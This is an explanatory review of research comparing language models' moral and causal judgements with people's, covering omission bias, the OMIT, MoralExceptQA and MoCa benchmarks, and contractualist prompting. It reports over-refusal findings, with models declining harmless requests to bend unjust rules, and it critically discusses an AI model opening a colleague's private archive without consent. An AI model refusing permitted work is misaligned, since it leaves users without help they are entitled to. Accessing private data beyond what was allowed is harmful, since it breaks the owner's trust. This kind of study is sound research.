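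The second study, with 474 new participants, found a preference for inaction and a tendency to say "no" in the models. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, named GPT-4o as an exception to the "no" tendency. The third study used everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Changing the wording shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7. According to Dolan, people did not show the models' strong omission bias in these stories either. The human bias therefore seems to depend on the kind of story, as the OffTheRails result also suggests.

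In the fourth study, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find where the biases came from. One had only its initial training on text, one was further trained as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, was further trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases. Maier told Dolan that the biases were caused by training the model towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour.

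This is good evidence that chatbot training can produce the biases, though it comes from one family of models and doesn't show which part of the training was responsible. Raters may have preferred cautious replies, or the model may have generalised from examples of refusing harmful requests. The lack of bias in the other two versions is not evidence of sound judgement, because a model that answered at random would show no bias either.

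### The "no" habit in newer models

Some survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for this tendency in models and found that they tended to answer "no" instead, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. In English, changing neutral A/B options to yes/no raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

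In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas, some from Cheung and colleagues' set. Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. On Huang's scale, a model that answers "no" to every question scores −1 and one that answers "yes" to every question scores +1. With its reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when "yes" came before "no" in the prompt, although Huang could decode only some of its planned answers.

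Reversing the order of the options showed that −0.21 of this score came from a bias towards the option printed last, and −0.70 from the answer word. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model showed no clear bias towards the negative verdict. The original bias was apparently towards the word "no" itself rather than towards rejecting what the question proposed.

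GPT-5.6 Luna had a different bias, towards the affirmative verdict. With its reasoning off and neutral answer labels, it favoured that verdict by 0.42, tending to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. On the yes/no questions it scored only −0.08 and appeared almost unbiased, but a pull towards the word "no" may have hidden the preference.

Reasoning reduced both problems without removing them. Sonnet 4.5's score moved 0.70 closer to zero, and Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict fell to 0.22 at the highest setting tested. Huang also let models state their decision in their own words and had two other models classify the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies, and these decisions correlated strongly with the models' numerical ratings of each option (median correlation 0.87). Avoiding yes/no answers therefore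 seems a practical way to measure a model's moral judgement.

### OMIT: 218 pairs of dilemmas

Cheung and colleagues' 13 moral dilemmas are too few to compare individual models reliably, so Lee and colleagues built a larger set, called OMIT, from 680 ambiguous dilemmas in an existing collection. GPT-5 rewrote the dilemmas as pairs like the two deer stories. GPT-4.1 mini then answered each pair five times, following a different moral theory each time. Lee and colleagues kept the 218 pairs in which one theory led GPT-4.1 mini to favour one outcome consistently and another led it to favour the opposite.

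They tested eight models, which had to answer "yes" or "no" without explanation. The table gives the proportion of pairs with each kind of answer:

| Model | Inaction in both frames | Action in both frames | Same outcome in both frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.550 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.491 | 0.050 | 0.459 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.450 | 0.023 | 0.528 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.298 | 0.046 | 0.656 |
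| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.274 | 0.084 | 0.642 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.165 | 0.014 | 0.821 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.063 | 0.227 | 0.710 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias but the highest rate of action bias, and it was less consistent than Llama 3.1 70B. A low rate of omission bias alone is therefore not a sign that a model is consistent.

In each of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the larger of the two models had less omission bias. Lee and colleagues don't claim that this holds generally, because there are only three pairs and the models in a pair may also differ in their training. The rates for five other models ranged from 0.060 for GPT-4o to 0.252 for GLM-4.6, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.179.

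The rates would be lower for a less contested set of dilemmas. The average rate across the eight models was about 0.30, but about 0.17 when the researchers drew pairs at random from all 657 usable ones. OMIT also has no human participants, so it can't show whether any of these models is more biased than people.

It also cannot show how much of the measured bias is a habit of saying "no". GPT-4o, which did not show that habit in the earlier version of Cheung and colleagues' paper, has a very low rate here, which suggests that the habit contributes to the higher rates of other models. But Sonnet 4.5, which said "no" to almost everything in Huang's approve/oppose questions, answered "no" in both frames for fewer than one in five OMIT pairs, so the strength of the habit evidently depends on the question.

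### Four attempts to reduce the bias

Lee and colleagues then tried four changes to the prompt. One asked for step-by-step reasoning. Another asked the model to state a general moral principle before turning to the yes/no question. In the other two, the model gave a tentative answer first and then either argued for the opposite answer or imagined the situation with the default reversed. The averages across the eight models were:

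| Prompt | Inaction in both | Action in both | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.300 | 0.062 | 0.637 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.717 |
| Principle first | 0.207 | 0.111 | 0.682 |
| Argue for the opposite | 0.404 | 0.053 | 0.543 |
| Imagine the default reversed | 0.567 | 0.013 | 0.420 |

Step-by-step reasoning reduced omission bias in all eight models, but on average only half of the reduction came from more consistent answers, and the other half came from a shift to action bias. Stating a principle first helped most models, but raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 0.491 to 0.896.

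The two prompts that asked for a tentative answer gave worse results on average. Lee and colleagues suggest that models may lean towards inaction when a case is uncertain, and that reasoning after a first answer may only justify it. This would explain why asking the model to imagine the reversed default did not help, even though it directs the model to the comparison that reveals the inconsistency.

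In 517 cases, a model had originally chosen inaction in both frames. With step-by-step reasoning, 270 of these became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 switched to action in both frames. The written reasoning mentioned moral principles or duties in 61% of the cases that became consistent, but also in 62% of those that switched to action in both.

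## Rules, agreement and exceptions

A model that states a moral principle before answering still has to decide whether the case is an exception to it. People do this easily with the rule against cutting in line. In a study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, 88% of participants said that a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar may order without waiting, but only 5% would let someone skip ahead because their flight leaves in three hours. Jin, Levine and colleagues call this ability moral flexibility in *When to Make Exceptions* (2022). A memorised list of exceptions can't fully explain it, because people also have opinions about situations they have never encountered, such as whether someone may paint a neighbour's mailbox blue for a million dollars.

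### Three ways to judge someone who cuts in line

Suppose ten people are waiting at a deli, and each order takes two minutes. A customer who has already queued opens her bag and finds the wrong sandwich. Replacing it would take one minute. May she go straight to the front?

Someone who simply applies the rule will say no, because she would be cutting in line.

Someone who weighs outcomes will say she may go first, because ten people each lose one minute while she avoids a 20-minute wait. But the same reasoning would let a newcomer go first if they wanted only a bottle of water, which also takes a minute to serve.

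A third approach is to ask what the people affected would agree to. The people in the queue would probably agree that wrong orders should be corrected first, since any of them might be given the wrong sandwich, and a customer who comes back with one has already waited her turn. They have less reason to let the newcomer go ahead of them, since he hasn't waited.

It matters here whether the ten people are agreeing to a general practice or to a single exception. They benefit from the practice, but with a single exception each of them loses a minute and gets nothing for it, so they have no reason to agree unless they care about the customer.

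The third approach comes from contractualism, the view that what is right depends on what the people affected would agree to or could not reasonably reject. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, reviews its main versions. John Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. T. M. Scanlon asked which principles nobody could reasonably reject. David Gauthier started from self-interest and argued that people who accept moral limits do better over time because others are willing to cooperate with them. All three described what morality requires, but psychologists have used the idea to explain how people make moral judgements. Virtual bargaining is their term for imagining what everyone would agree to if they could negotiate.

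### What if everyone felt free to do it?

People can also test an action by imagining it as a general permission. Many feel obliged to vote, although one vote almost never decides a national election and staying at home breaks no law. They often explain this with something like "What if everybody did that?" *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) calls this universalization, and considers what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do the same. The literal question would make it wrong to be a dentist, since society would collapse if everyone became one. The revised question allows it, because most people already feel free to become dentists and few want to.

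This version makes an unusual prediction about actions that do no harm until too many people take them. In one experiment, 20 people on holiday fish in a lake, and a powerful new hook comes on the market. Up to two of them could use it safely, but if more than seven did, the fish would die out. John wants to use the hook, and he knows that nobody else will. In one scenario, the others have no interest in catching more fish. In the other, all 19 would like to use the hook but have decided not to because they worry about the fish.

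John's hook does no harm in either version, so someone who considers only actual outcomes should judge the two alike. But if everyone felt free to use the hook, the fish would survive in the first version and die out in the second. In the first version, 76% of participants said that John may use it, compared with 44% in the second. These figures exclude nearly 400 of the 1,000 people recruited, who failed control questions about the story or its premises.

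The participants might instead have taken the fact that 19 people held back as a sign of a norm against the hook. A further experiment tested this by keeping the others' behaviour constant. In both versions, the others would all have liked to use the hook but held back because of a personal commitment to traditional fishing. 51% of participants said that John may use a hook when too many hooks would destroy the fish, compared with 93% when no number of hooks would do any damage.

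Levine and colleagues express the prediction as a formula:

*P*(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(τ(*U*(0) − *U*(*n*)) + β))

Here *n* is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, and *U*(*n*) is how well things would go for everyone if they all did. τ sets how strongly the imagined outcome affects the judgement, and β sets how lenient people are when it makes no difference. If *U* is 0 while the fish survive and −1 once they die out, a τ of 1.4 and a β of −1.15 give 76% approval in the first case and 44% in the second. Two free parameters can fit any two percentages, so a more demanding test was to move the danger point from between 4 and 7 hooks to between 10 and 13. The drop in approval moved with it.

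However, only some participants judged this way. When each person answered for six different values of *n*, 55% always said that John may use the hook and 18% always said that he may not. The pattern came from the remaining 27%, whose answers changed with *n*. Children aged 4 to 11 showed a weaker version of the effect in a story about taking stones from a path, although most gave the same answer whether or not other children wanted stones too.

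Universalization also gives different answers depending on how one describes the customer. If everyone in a hurry felt free to go to the front of the deli queue, there would be no queue, but hardly anyone would notice if everyone who had been given the wrong sandwich did so. Levine and colleagues leave how people choose the description to future research.

### Testing models on exceptions

Jin and colleagues turned studies of this kind into a test for language models called MoralExceptQA. It has 148 vignettes about three rules, which the researchers chose to represent different kinds of norm:

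- Don't cut in line (66 vignettes). This is a social convention that people learn from their own culture.
- Don't interfere with someone else's property (54 vignettes). Many cultures share this rule. A stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, or threatens to kill his son if he refuses. The requests range from painting the mailbox to demolishing the house.
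- Don't jump into the pool in a "cannonball" (28 vignettes). The researchers invented this rule for a summer camp, either because splashes would ruin children's art or because the noise would distract them.

The pool stories are useful because nobody could have learned the exceptions beforehand. When the rule was meant to prevent noise, 70% of participants excused a girl who jumped in to escape a bee. When it was meant to protect the art, only 32% excused a girl who was too small to make much noise but still made a big splash.

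A model has to predict whether most people would allow the exception, which they did in 39% of the vignettes. Jin and colleagues tested several models, including InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and Delphi++, which was trained on more than 1.7 million ethical judgements. They then designed MoralCoT, a chain-of-thought prompt for InstructGPT with a series of questions about the purpose of the rule, whether the act would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose from it. Each question comes with the model's earlier answers, and the last is whether it is OK to break the rule, taking all this into account.

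The main measure was a weighted F1 score, which is low for a model that gets one of the two answers right only by neglecting the other. All figures are percentages:

| | F1 | Accuracy | Errors from sticking to the rule | F1, queue | F1, property | F1, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 45.99 | 60.81 | 100.00 | 33.33 | 70.60 | 33.33 |
| Delphi++ | 58.27 | 62.16 | 76.79 | 36.61 | 70.60 | 40.81 |
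| InstructGPT | 53.94 | 64.36 | 98.52 | 42.40 | 70.00 | 50.48 |
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 64.47 | 66.05 | 66.96 | 62.10 | 70.68 | 54.04 |

The MoralCoT prompt raised InstructGPT's F1 by 10.53 points, putting it 6.20 points above Delphi++, but raised its accuracy by less than two points. With the prompt, the model allowed more of the exceptions that people would have allowed, but also more of those they would have refused, which it had almost never allowed without the prompt. Nearly all the improvement was in the queueing stories, and on property the prompt did no better than answering "no" every time. The model's probabilities also moved further from the human split of opinion. Cross-entropy, which penalises confident answers people don't share, doubled from 1.59 to 3.20.

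### What the gain shows about contractualism

There is only weak evidence that the model did better with MoralCoT because it reasoned as contractualists think people do, although the method's name and design suggest this. None of the steps is about what the people affected would agree to. Someone who judges purely by outcomes would also want to know who gains and who loses, and someone who believes in applying rules may still consider their purpose. The main comparison also lacks a generic step-by-step reasoning prompt, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from MoralCoT's particular questions.

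In their error analysis, Jin and colleagues scored InstructGPT's answers to the intermediate questions separately. It did best on how much harm the act would cause, with an F1 of 55.0, and worst on whether the act fitted the purpose of the rule, with 36.6, which is below the 41.5 for random guessing. The purpose question matters most to the theory, so the model's better verdicts probably did not come from understanding what the rules were for.

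Its explanations in response to an ordinary prompt had similar problems. In 79% of cases the model quoted the rule without mentioning what was special about the situation. It sometimes kept the ban on cannonballs even when there was no art class to disturb. It also left out many of the people affected, such as those who would have to wait longer. In the stories about a bathroom queue, vignettes with more similar wording got more similar verdicts, with a correlation of 0.90. Across the whole set this correlation was only 0.19, so wording can't account for most of its answers.

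These are early results about a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, and all the human participants lived in the United States. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) translates the same vignettes to test whether a model's answers change with the language of the prompt, and warns against treating the answers in each language as the norms of its speakers.

Models later than InstructGPT still tend to stick to rules, at least when users ask for help. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested seven families of models on requests to get round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models declined 75% of the requests, even when the request involved nothing dangerous and the model itself discussed what was wrong with the rule. This task differs from MoralExceptQA because a model can consider an exception justified and still refuse to help with it. Training to refuse harmful requests could cause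 such refusals even in models that understand exceptions.

### Rules as stored agreements

In *Resource-rational contractualism*, first published online in 2024, Levine, Chater and colleagues explain why people rely on rules even if agreement is the ideal. Negotiating takes time and effort, so people in a queue can't negotiate every time someone wants to pass them. People therefore use quicker methods, such as rules, that usually lead to the arrangement a negotiation would have produced. "Resource-rational" means making the best use of limited time, information and mental effort.

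People can save effort on negotiation in two ways. They can replace a real negotiation with an imagined one, or with the remembered result of an earlier one. They can also settle many cases at once, by agreeing on a rule or on how much weight each person's welfare should have. A rule such as "don't cut in line" does both, because it is a stored agreement about a whole class of cases, and following it takes almost no thought. Universalization is in between, since it uses imagination to find a rule.

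The theory's standard for what rational people would agree to comes from the mathematician John Nash. Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would get nothing and refuse. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains instead of the sum. Giving each person five tokens produces 5 × 10 = 50, more than any other division.

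When should someone stop following the rule and think harder? Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, apply the theory to AI systems and suggest choosing the method that maximises the expected value of

Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*ₙ − *C*

where each Δ*u* is one person's gain from the resulting arrangement and *C* is the cost of using the method. Suppose that following a rule produces a mutual benefit of 10 at a cost of 1, and imagining a negotiation produces 11 at a cost of 5. The rule is better, by 9 to 6. If the situation is so unusual that negotiation would find an arrangement worth 40, imagining one is clearly worth the effort.

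The formula conveys the idea, but it has a technical flaw, because the method it selects can depend on the arbitrary unit used to measure utility. If the unit is ten times smaller, costs become ten times larger, while the product of two people's gains becomes 100 times larger. Levine, Franklin and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to state the problem, and their experiment uses a simpler test. The model should follow a rule if the situation is ordinary or the stakes are low, and simulate a negotiation if the situation is unusual and the stakes are at least moderate.

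This test is doubtful as a description of people. The footbridge case is unusual and the stakes are very high, yet most people still refuse to push the man. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) makes the related objection that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which method of judgement people use.

### Four prompts for an AI assistant

Levine, Franklin and colleagues tried the approach on DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini. They gave each model one of four prompts: just answer yes or no, apply simple rules, simulate a negotiation, or use the test above to choose between rules and negotiation.

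They developed the prompts on 130 stories about Hank and his neighbour. In a "hard" story, a stranger offers Hank $1 million to replace one flower in the neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one. In an "easy" story, the stranger offers ten cents to have concrete poured down the drains. The main test used 240 stories about AI assistants, which the researchers wrote with help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, an assistant needs an old work email to save a project, but the email is in the private archive of Chloe, a colleague who can't be reached. The project would bring the team a $1.2 million bonus and secure Chloe's job for two years.

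The models scored nearly perfectly on the easy stories with all four prompts. On the hard ones, they did badly when told to apply simple rules and were almost always "correct" when told to simulate a negotiation, but negotiation also used the most text. When the models could choose their approach, both accuracy and length fell in between. DeepSeek R1 would not open Chloe's archive when asked for a plain answer or told to apply rules, but would when told to negotiate or to choose for itself. The smallest model, o4-mini, gained the most from being allowed to choose.

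The experiment shows that a prompt can make a model spend more effort on unusual cases, but not that the model's judgements become more human or more correct. The researchers set the right answers themselves, according to what would benefit everyone, and made breaking the rule right in every hard story and wrong in every easy one. The negotiation prompt told the model to look for mutual benefit and to treat the result as the moral answer, which is close to the criterion the researchers used to mark its answers.

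Levine, Franklin and colleagues see prompting as only a beginning. They suggest training models on examples of contractualist reasoning, or rewarding them for answers that are accurate and take little computation. They also hope such systems would interpret rules more sensibly. For example, a driverless car might treat a sign reading "emergency vehicles only" as allowing an ordinary car taking a doctor to a patient.

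### Whose agreement, and is it agreement?

The psychological theory appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in June 2026 with 27 commentaries. Several concern people or other beings with little or no power to bargain. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, points out that people make moral judgements about animals and future generations that are hard to explain as agreements. Animals can't negotiate, and people not yet born have nothing to offer in return. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, argue that strategic self-interest can't explain judgements about unequal relationships without separate principles of fairness. Nash's solution gives less to someone who would go hungry without a deal than to someone who would hardly notice.

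The theory's proponents acknowledge that many people think those without bargaining power still have basic rights. One remedy is to change the conditions of the imagined agreement, as Rawls did by having people agree without knowing who they would be. *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, by Gabriel and Franklin, who also co-wrote the AI proposal, recommends a version based on impartial deliberation. This deals with unequal power, but the moral conclusions then depend largely on a standard of impartiality that people must accept before any bargaining starts.

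Other theories could also explain rules as a way to save effort. Lieder, Cheung and Maier argue in *What is Morality for?* that one could equally treat rules as shortcuts to the best overall consequences. Evidence that people think harder about unusual cases would then support both theories. Their predictions differ in cases like the ten tokens, where the largest total leaves someone with nothing.

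Another worry is that an imagined agreement is not consent. Hank's neighbour might happily give up a flower for a share of $1 million, but the story says that Hank may spend the money however he likes, so the neighbour may never receive the payment that the imagined bargain includes. Egocentrism also limits people's ability to simulate negotiations, according to research cited in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism* (Mullen and Bauman, 2026). A model that works for one party might have a similar weakness.

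Contractualists can reply that imagined agreement is meant to test whether an action could be justified to everyone it affects, not to replace consent. Levine, Franklin and colleagues also see a role for real negotiation, especially in new situations that involve many people, and suggest that a human committee could accept or reject the bargains that models produce. In one of their examples, every neighbour has actually agreed to a late New Year's Eve party, so a system that knows this could justify an exception to the noise rules.

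Chloe hasn't agreed to anything. Her consent is easy to predict because the story states that she wants the project to succeed and that the email isn't sensitive. An assistant at work would have to guess both. Even if she would have said yes this time, she might prefer a general rule that assistants never open her archive without asking. The negotiation prompt steers the model away from that possibility with an instruction to assume that its answer need not set a precedent. But the same model may be running as an assistant in thousands of offices, so its answer becomes a policy even if no one intended it to. Universalization would therefore be the better test here. If every assistant felt free to open private files whenever it predicted that the owner would agree, some of those predictions would be wrong, and no one could rely on a private archive staying private.

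## Comparing the weight people and models give to each factor

Most of the experiments described so far vary one or two factors at a time, and each uses its own stories and rating scale. They can show that rule-breaking affects judgements of cause, or that personal force affects judgements of permissibility, but they make it hard to compare how sensitive models and people are to many such factors. Nie and colleagues built *MoCa*, the collection that includes the merry-go-round story, to make that comparison. They combined stories from 24 papers and analysed the human and model answers in the same way.

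### The stories and their labels

The 144 causal stories come from 20 papers and the 62 moral stories from four, all dating from 1976 to 2021. Many of the original experiments used rating scales, so the researchers changed each question to a yes-or-no one. In September 2022 they recruited online participants in the United States and Britain, who each judged five or six stories. Each story received 25 answers, for a total of 5,150.

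Two annotators then recorded which of the six causal factors each causal story contained and highlighted the words that showed each one. Their factor labels overlapped by 0.89, where 1 would mean identical labels. The moral labels came from the original papers. Four of the five moral factors are the ones confirmed in *Moral judgment reloaded*. The fifth, locus of intervention, is whether the agent acts on the thing causing the harm, such as a runaway train, or on the people at risk, such as workers on the track. People usually prefer to act on the train.

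### Agreement with three possible answers

Nie and colleagues labelled each story "yes" if more than 60% of participants said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise. They labelled the models' answers the same way, using the probability of "yes". Agreement is the percentage of stories for which the two labels match.

Chat models gave a single reply instead of probabilities. They could also answer "not sure", which the researchers counted as ambiguous. Because of this difference, the researchers warn against comparing chat models with the older completion models, which continue a text.

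| | Causal agreement (%) | Moral agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Curie (completion) | 36.8 | 26.6 |
| text-davinci-002 (completion) | 37.8 | 32.3 |
| text-davinci-003 (completion) | 41.3 | 20.2 |
| Claude v1 (chat) | 36.1 | 37.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (chat) | 35.4 | 40.3 |
| GPT-4 (chat) | 43.1 | 41.9 |
| Always "no" | 34.7 | 16.1 |
| Always "ambiguous" | 31.9 | 46.8 |

The last two rows follow from the number of stories with each label. Among the causal stories, 48 are "yes", 50 "no" and 46 "ambiguous". Among the moral stories, 23 are "yes", 10 "no" and 29 "ambiguous". GPT-4 had the highest agreement of any model on both sets, but labelling every moral story "ambiguous" would have given higher agreement on the moral set.

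Agreement therefore depends on predicting both which way people lean and when they are divided. A model that always answers yes or no can't score above 53% on the moral stories, however well it predicts the majority. Nie and colleagues also report a measure called AUC, which leaves out the ambiguous stories. It is the chance that a model leans more towards "yes" on a randomly chosen "yes" story than on a randomly chosen "no" story, so guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4 scored 0.74 on the moral stories and 0.61 on the causal ones, although its agreement scores on the two sets were similar.

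The human labels are uncertain. If 65% of the population would say yes to a story, a sample of 25 people would give it the label "ambiguous" about 37% of the time. A second group of participants would probably not reproduce all the labels, so even a perfect model of human opinion would score below 100%.

text-davinci-003 shows how misleading the score can be. OpenAI made it by training text-davinci-002 further with human feedback. Its causal agreement was 3.5 points higher than its predecessor's, which is less than the margin of error on either score. Its moral agreement was 12.1 points lower. But its moral AUC fell only from 0.67 to 0.61, while its cross-entropy, the penalty for overconfident answers, rose from 0.74 to 2.61. The newer model apparently ranked the moral stories almost as well as the old one but gave much more extreme answers, and an extreme answer never matches an ambiguous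 label.

The published margins of error are also probably too small. A score of 20.2% on 62 stories would mean 12.5 matches, which suggests that the researchers scored each story twice. If they counted the two scores as independent, the margin for GPT-4's moral agreement should be about 12 points, not the 8.9 they report.

### Personas and a search for better prompts

To get a wider range of answers, Nie and colleagues also asked two completion models to respond as 25 invented characters, with descriptions such as "Jane Smith is a liberal activist". Averaging the characters' answers lowered text-davinci-002's agreement on the moral stories from 32.3% to 28.9%. Individual characters scored between 18.5% (an anti-vaccine activist) and 37.1% ("Allen Lee is a really cool guy"). The choice of character mattered less on the causal stories, where scores ranged only from 36.8% to 42.0%. Allen Lee's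 advantage may not extend to new stories, because the researchers picked out the best and worst characters after seeing the scores and there is no obvious reason why his description should lead to more typical moral judgements.

They also searched for better prompts automatically. A language model suggested 200 descriptions of a man called James, and the search kept the one that made the human answers to five stories most probable. For moral judgement it chose "James is a consequentialist", meaning someone who judges acts by their results. This description raised text-davinci-002's agreement on the remaining stories to 40.4%. For causal judgement the search produced descriptions such as "very smart person", and text-davinci-003 did no better with the best one than without it.

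The moral result doesn't establish that people are fundamentally consequentialist, because the extra agreement most likely came from the ambiguous stories. With this prompt, the model's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, which means it had become worse at telling the acts people accepted from those they rejected. Nie and colleagues also reject the simple consequentialist interpretation. In one story, killing five children in an orphanage would save hundreds of others, and participants overwhelmingly refused.

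### The average marginal component effect

To measure the weight of each factor, Nie and colleagues borrowed from conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people judge options that combine several attributes and researchers work out how much each one affects the answers. Awad and colleagues had used it in the Moral Machine, their 2018 experiment on dilemmas for driverless cars.

The measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For a factor with two values, *A* and *B*, it is

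AMCE = average "yes" over all stories with value *A* − average "yes" over all stories with value *B*

Each yes from a person counts as 1 and each no as 0. For a model, the calculation uses the probability of "yes" instead. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means the factor makes no difference on average. "Marginal" means that the calculation averages over everything else in the stories.

Here are four invented moral stories, with invented answers:

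| Story | The harm is a | Force | People who say yes | Model's probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | means | personal | 15% | 30% |
| 2 | means | impersonal | 45% | 70% |
| 3 | side effect | personal | 35% | 30% |
| 4 | side effect | impersonal | 65% | 70% |

For people, the AMCE of a side effect compared with a means is the average of 35 and 65 minus the average of 15 and 45, or 20 percentage points. The AMCE of impersonal compared with personal force is 55 − 25, or 30 points. For the model, the two figures are 0 and 40. The model matches the human label on three of the four stories. However, whether the harm is a means has no effect on its answers, and it gives personal force more weight than people do.

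### When the stories are not random

This calculation works because the four stories contain every combination of the two factors equally often. In a conjoint experiment, random assignment achieves roughly the same balance. The MoCa stories come from separate experiments, each designed to test its author's idea, so some factors may tend to occur together.

Suppose the collection contains two more stories, one just like story 1 and one just like story 4. Personal force now usually goes with harm as a means, as it does when someone pushes a man off a footbridge. The model's answers average 56.7% for the side-effect stories and 43.3% for the means stories. Its AMCE for side effects is now 13 points, although the model still ignores the distinction. The human figure rises from 20 points to 30. Because the two factors are confounded, the AMCE for one includes influence from the other.

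Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of stories might bias the estimates, but argue that factors drawn from many different papers should be close to random. This argument is more plausible for the causal stories, which come from 20 papers, than for the moral ones, which come from four. The researchers also looked for pairs of causal stories for which the original experiment had found a significant difference, so people may appear more sensitive to the factors in this collection than they would in other stories.

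Averaging also hides interactions between factors. In the experiments by Icard and colleagues, breaking a rule raised the average causal rating by 2.24 points when the outcome needed both people, but lowered it by 0.93 when either was enough. With equal numbers of the two kinds of story, breaking a rule would raise the rating by 0.66 on average. With three "either" stories for every "both" story, it would lower the rating by 0.14, even though people judged each kind of story the same way as before. A model that rated rule-breakers 0.66 higher in every story would match the average human effect in the balanced set without showing the reversal.

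MoCa contains some of the stories from that experiment, so researchers could use it to look for the reversal. Many of its stories come in pairs that differ by only a few words. Comparing answers within each pair would preserve the original experiments' control, which is lost in the AMCE because it pools all the stories.

### Where the weights differed

With those reservations, these were the main differences between people and the models of 2023:

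| Factor | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal event | more likely to count as the cause, by about 25 points | stronger effect in text-davinci-003; no such effect in the smallest models |
| Type of norm | violating a prescriptive norm counts for more | same tendency in GPT-4, Claude v1 and text-davinci-002; opposite in text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Benefit to the agent | makes harm more acceptable | same tendency in Claude v1; opposite in text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 |
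| Inevitable harm | more acceptable than avoidable harm | much more acceptable to GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude v1 and GPT-4 than to the other models |
| Personal force | makes harm less acceptable | same tendency only in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 |
| Means or side effect | side effects are more acceptable | no clear preference in any model |

Neither size nor training method reliably made models weigh the factors more like people do. Like people, text-davinci-002 tended to focus on broken rules, but further training on human feedback produced a model that focused on unusual events instead. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo also learned from human feedback, but they differed on whether harm is more acceptable when it benefits the agent.

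That last disagreement with people may be welcome. Nie and colleagues point out that people often favour themselves when they act but want others to be altruistic. Raters who reward altruistic answers would therefore train a model to behave differently from themselves. The researchers add that a model has no life of its own to protect, so developers may want it to put others first.

The finding of "no clear preference" between means and side effects is weak evidence, because with a set of 62 stories the margin of error may have been too wide to detect a preference. Fränken and colleagues did find one in GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 using the OffTheRails stories, where the factors varied independently, although the models may have been responding only to the wording. The locus of intervention is even harder to assess. GPT-4 seemed to prefer acting on the source of the harm, but the margin of error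 included zero and, judging by the published totals, only ten labelled passages concern this factor.

A model could also disagree with people because it misread the story. To check, the researchers took ten mismatched answers on each task from each of four models and asked the models to explain them. GPT-3 Curie got the facts wrong in eight of its ten causal explanations and three of its ten moral ones. GPT-4 got them right in all 20. If GPT-4's explanations reflect how it reached its answers, its disagreements with people probably came from how it judged the facts. In the moral stories, the larger models tended to recommend inaction whatever the circumstances, unless the choice was to sacrifice themselves.

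### Recognising a factor without weighing it

The researchers also tested whether models could recognise the factors. They showed text-davinci-002 a few simple examples, then gave it a passage that an annotator had highlighted, named the factor, and asked which value applied. For instance, the model had to say whether a passage described a conjunctive or disjunctive structure. It was right 85.5% of the time for causal factors and 70.9% for moral ones. Always choosing the most common value would have been right 68.2% and 55.4% of the time, respectively.

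The model did best on the type of norm, at 97.3%. For harm as a means or a side effect, it scored 57.9%, below the 62.5% it would have scored by always choosing the most common value. A model can therefore recognise that a rule is prescriptive without giving the rule the weight people do, but it may ignore the difference between means and side effects because it can't recognise that difference. The test was also easier than reading a whole story, because a person had already picked out the relevant words and identified the factor they concerned.

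Supplying the labels might help a model that can label the factors but doesn't use them as people do. In a 2022 workshop version of the work, Nie and colleagues reported that such labels raised agreement from 56–60% to 69.7–72%. The scores in *MoCa* are much lower, so the two versions presumably measured agreement differently. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) has models work out a similar list of causal factors themselves.

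### The stories as a benchmark

Nie and colleagues offered their moral stories as a way to study the factors, not as "a flat benchmark to beat", and warned that a high score on *MoCa* would not show that a model is aligned with people. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks, has since reused 142 of the causal stories with a different question. It asks each model how most people would answer and tells it to reply "ambiguous" if opinion would be split about evenly. This tests whether a model can predict human judgements, which it might do without sharing them.

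Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the expected answer to 45% of the stories, where guessing would give 33%.

| Human label | Stories | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 48 | 38 |
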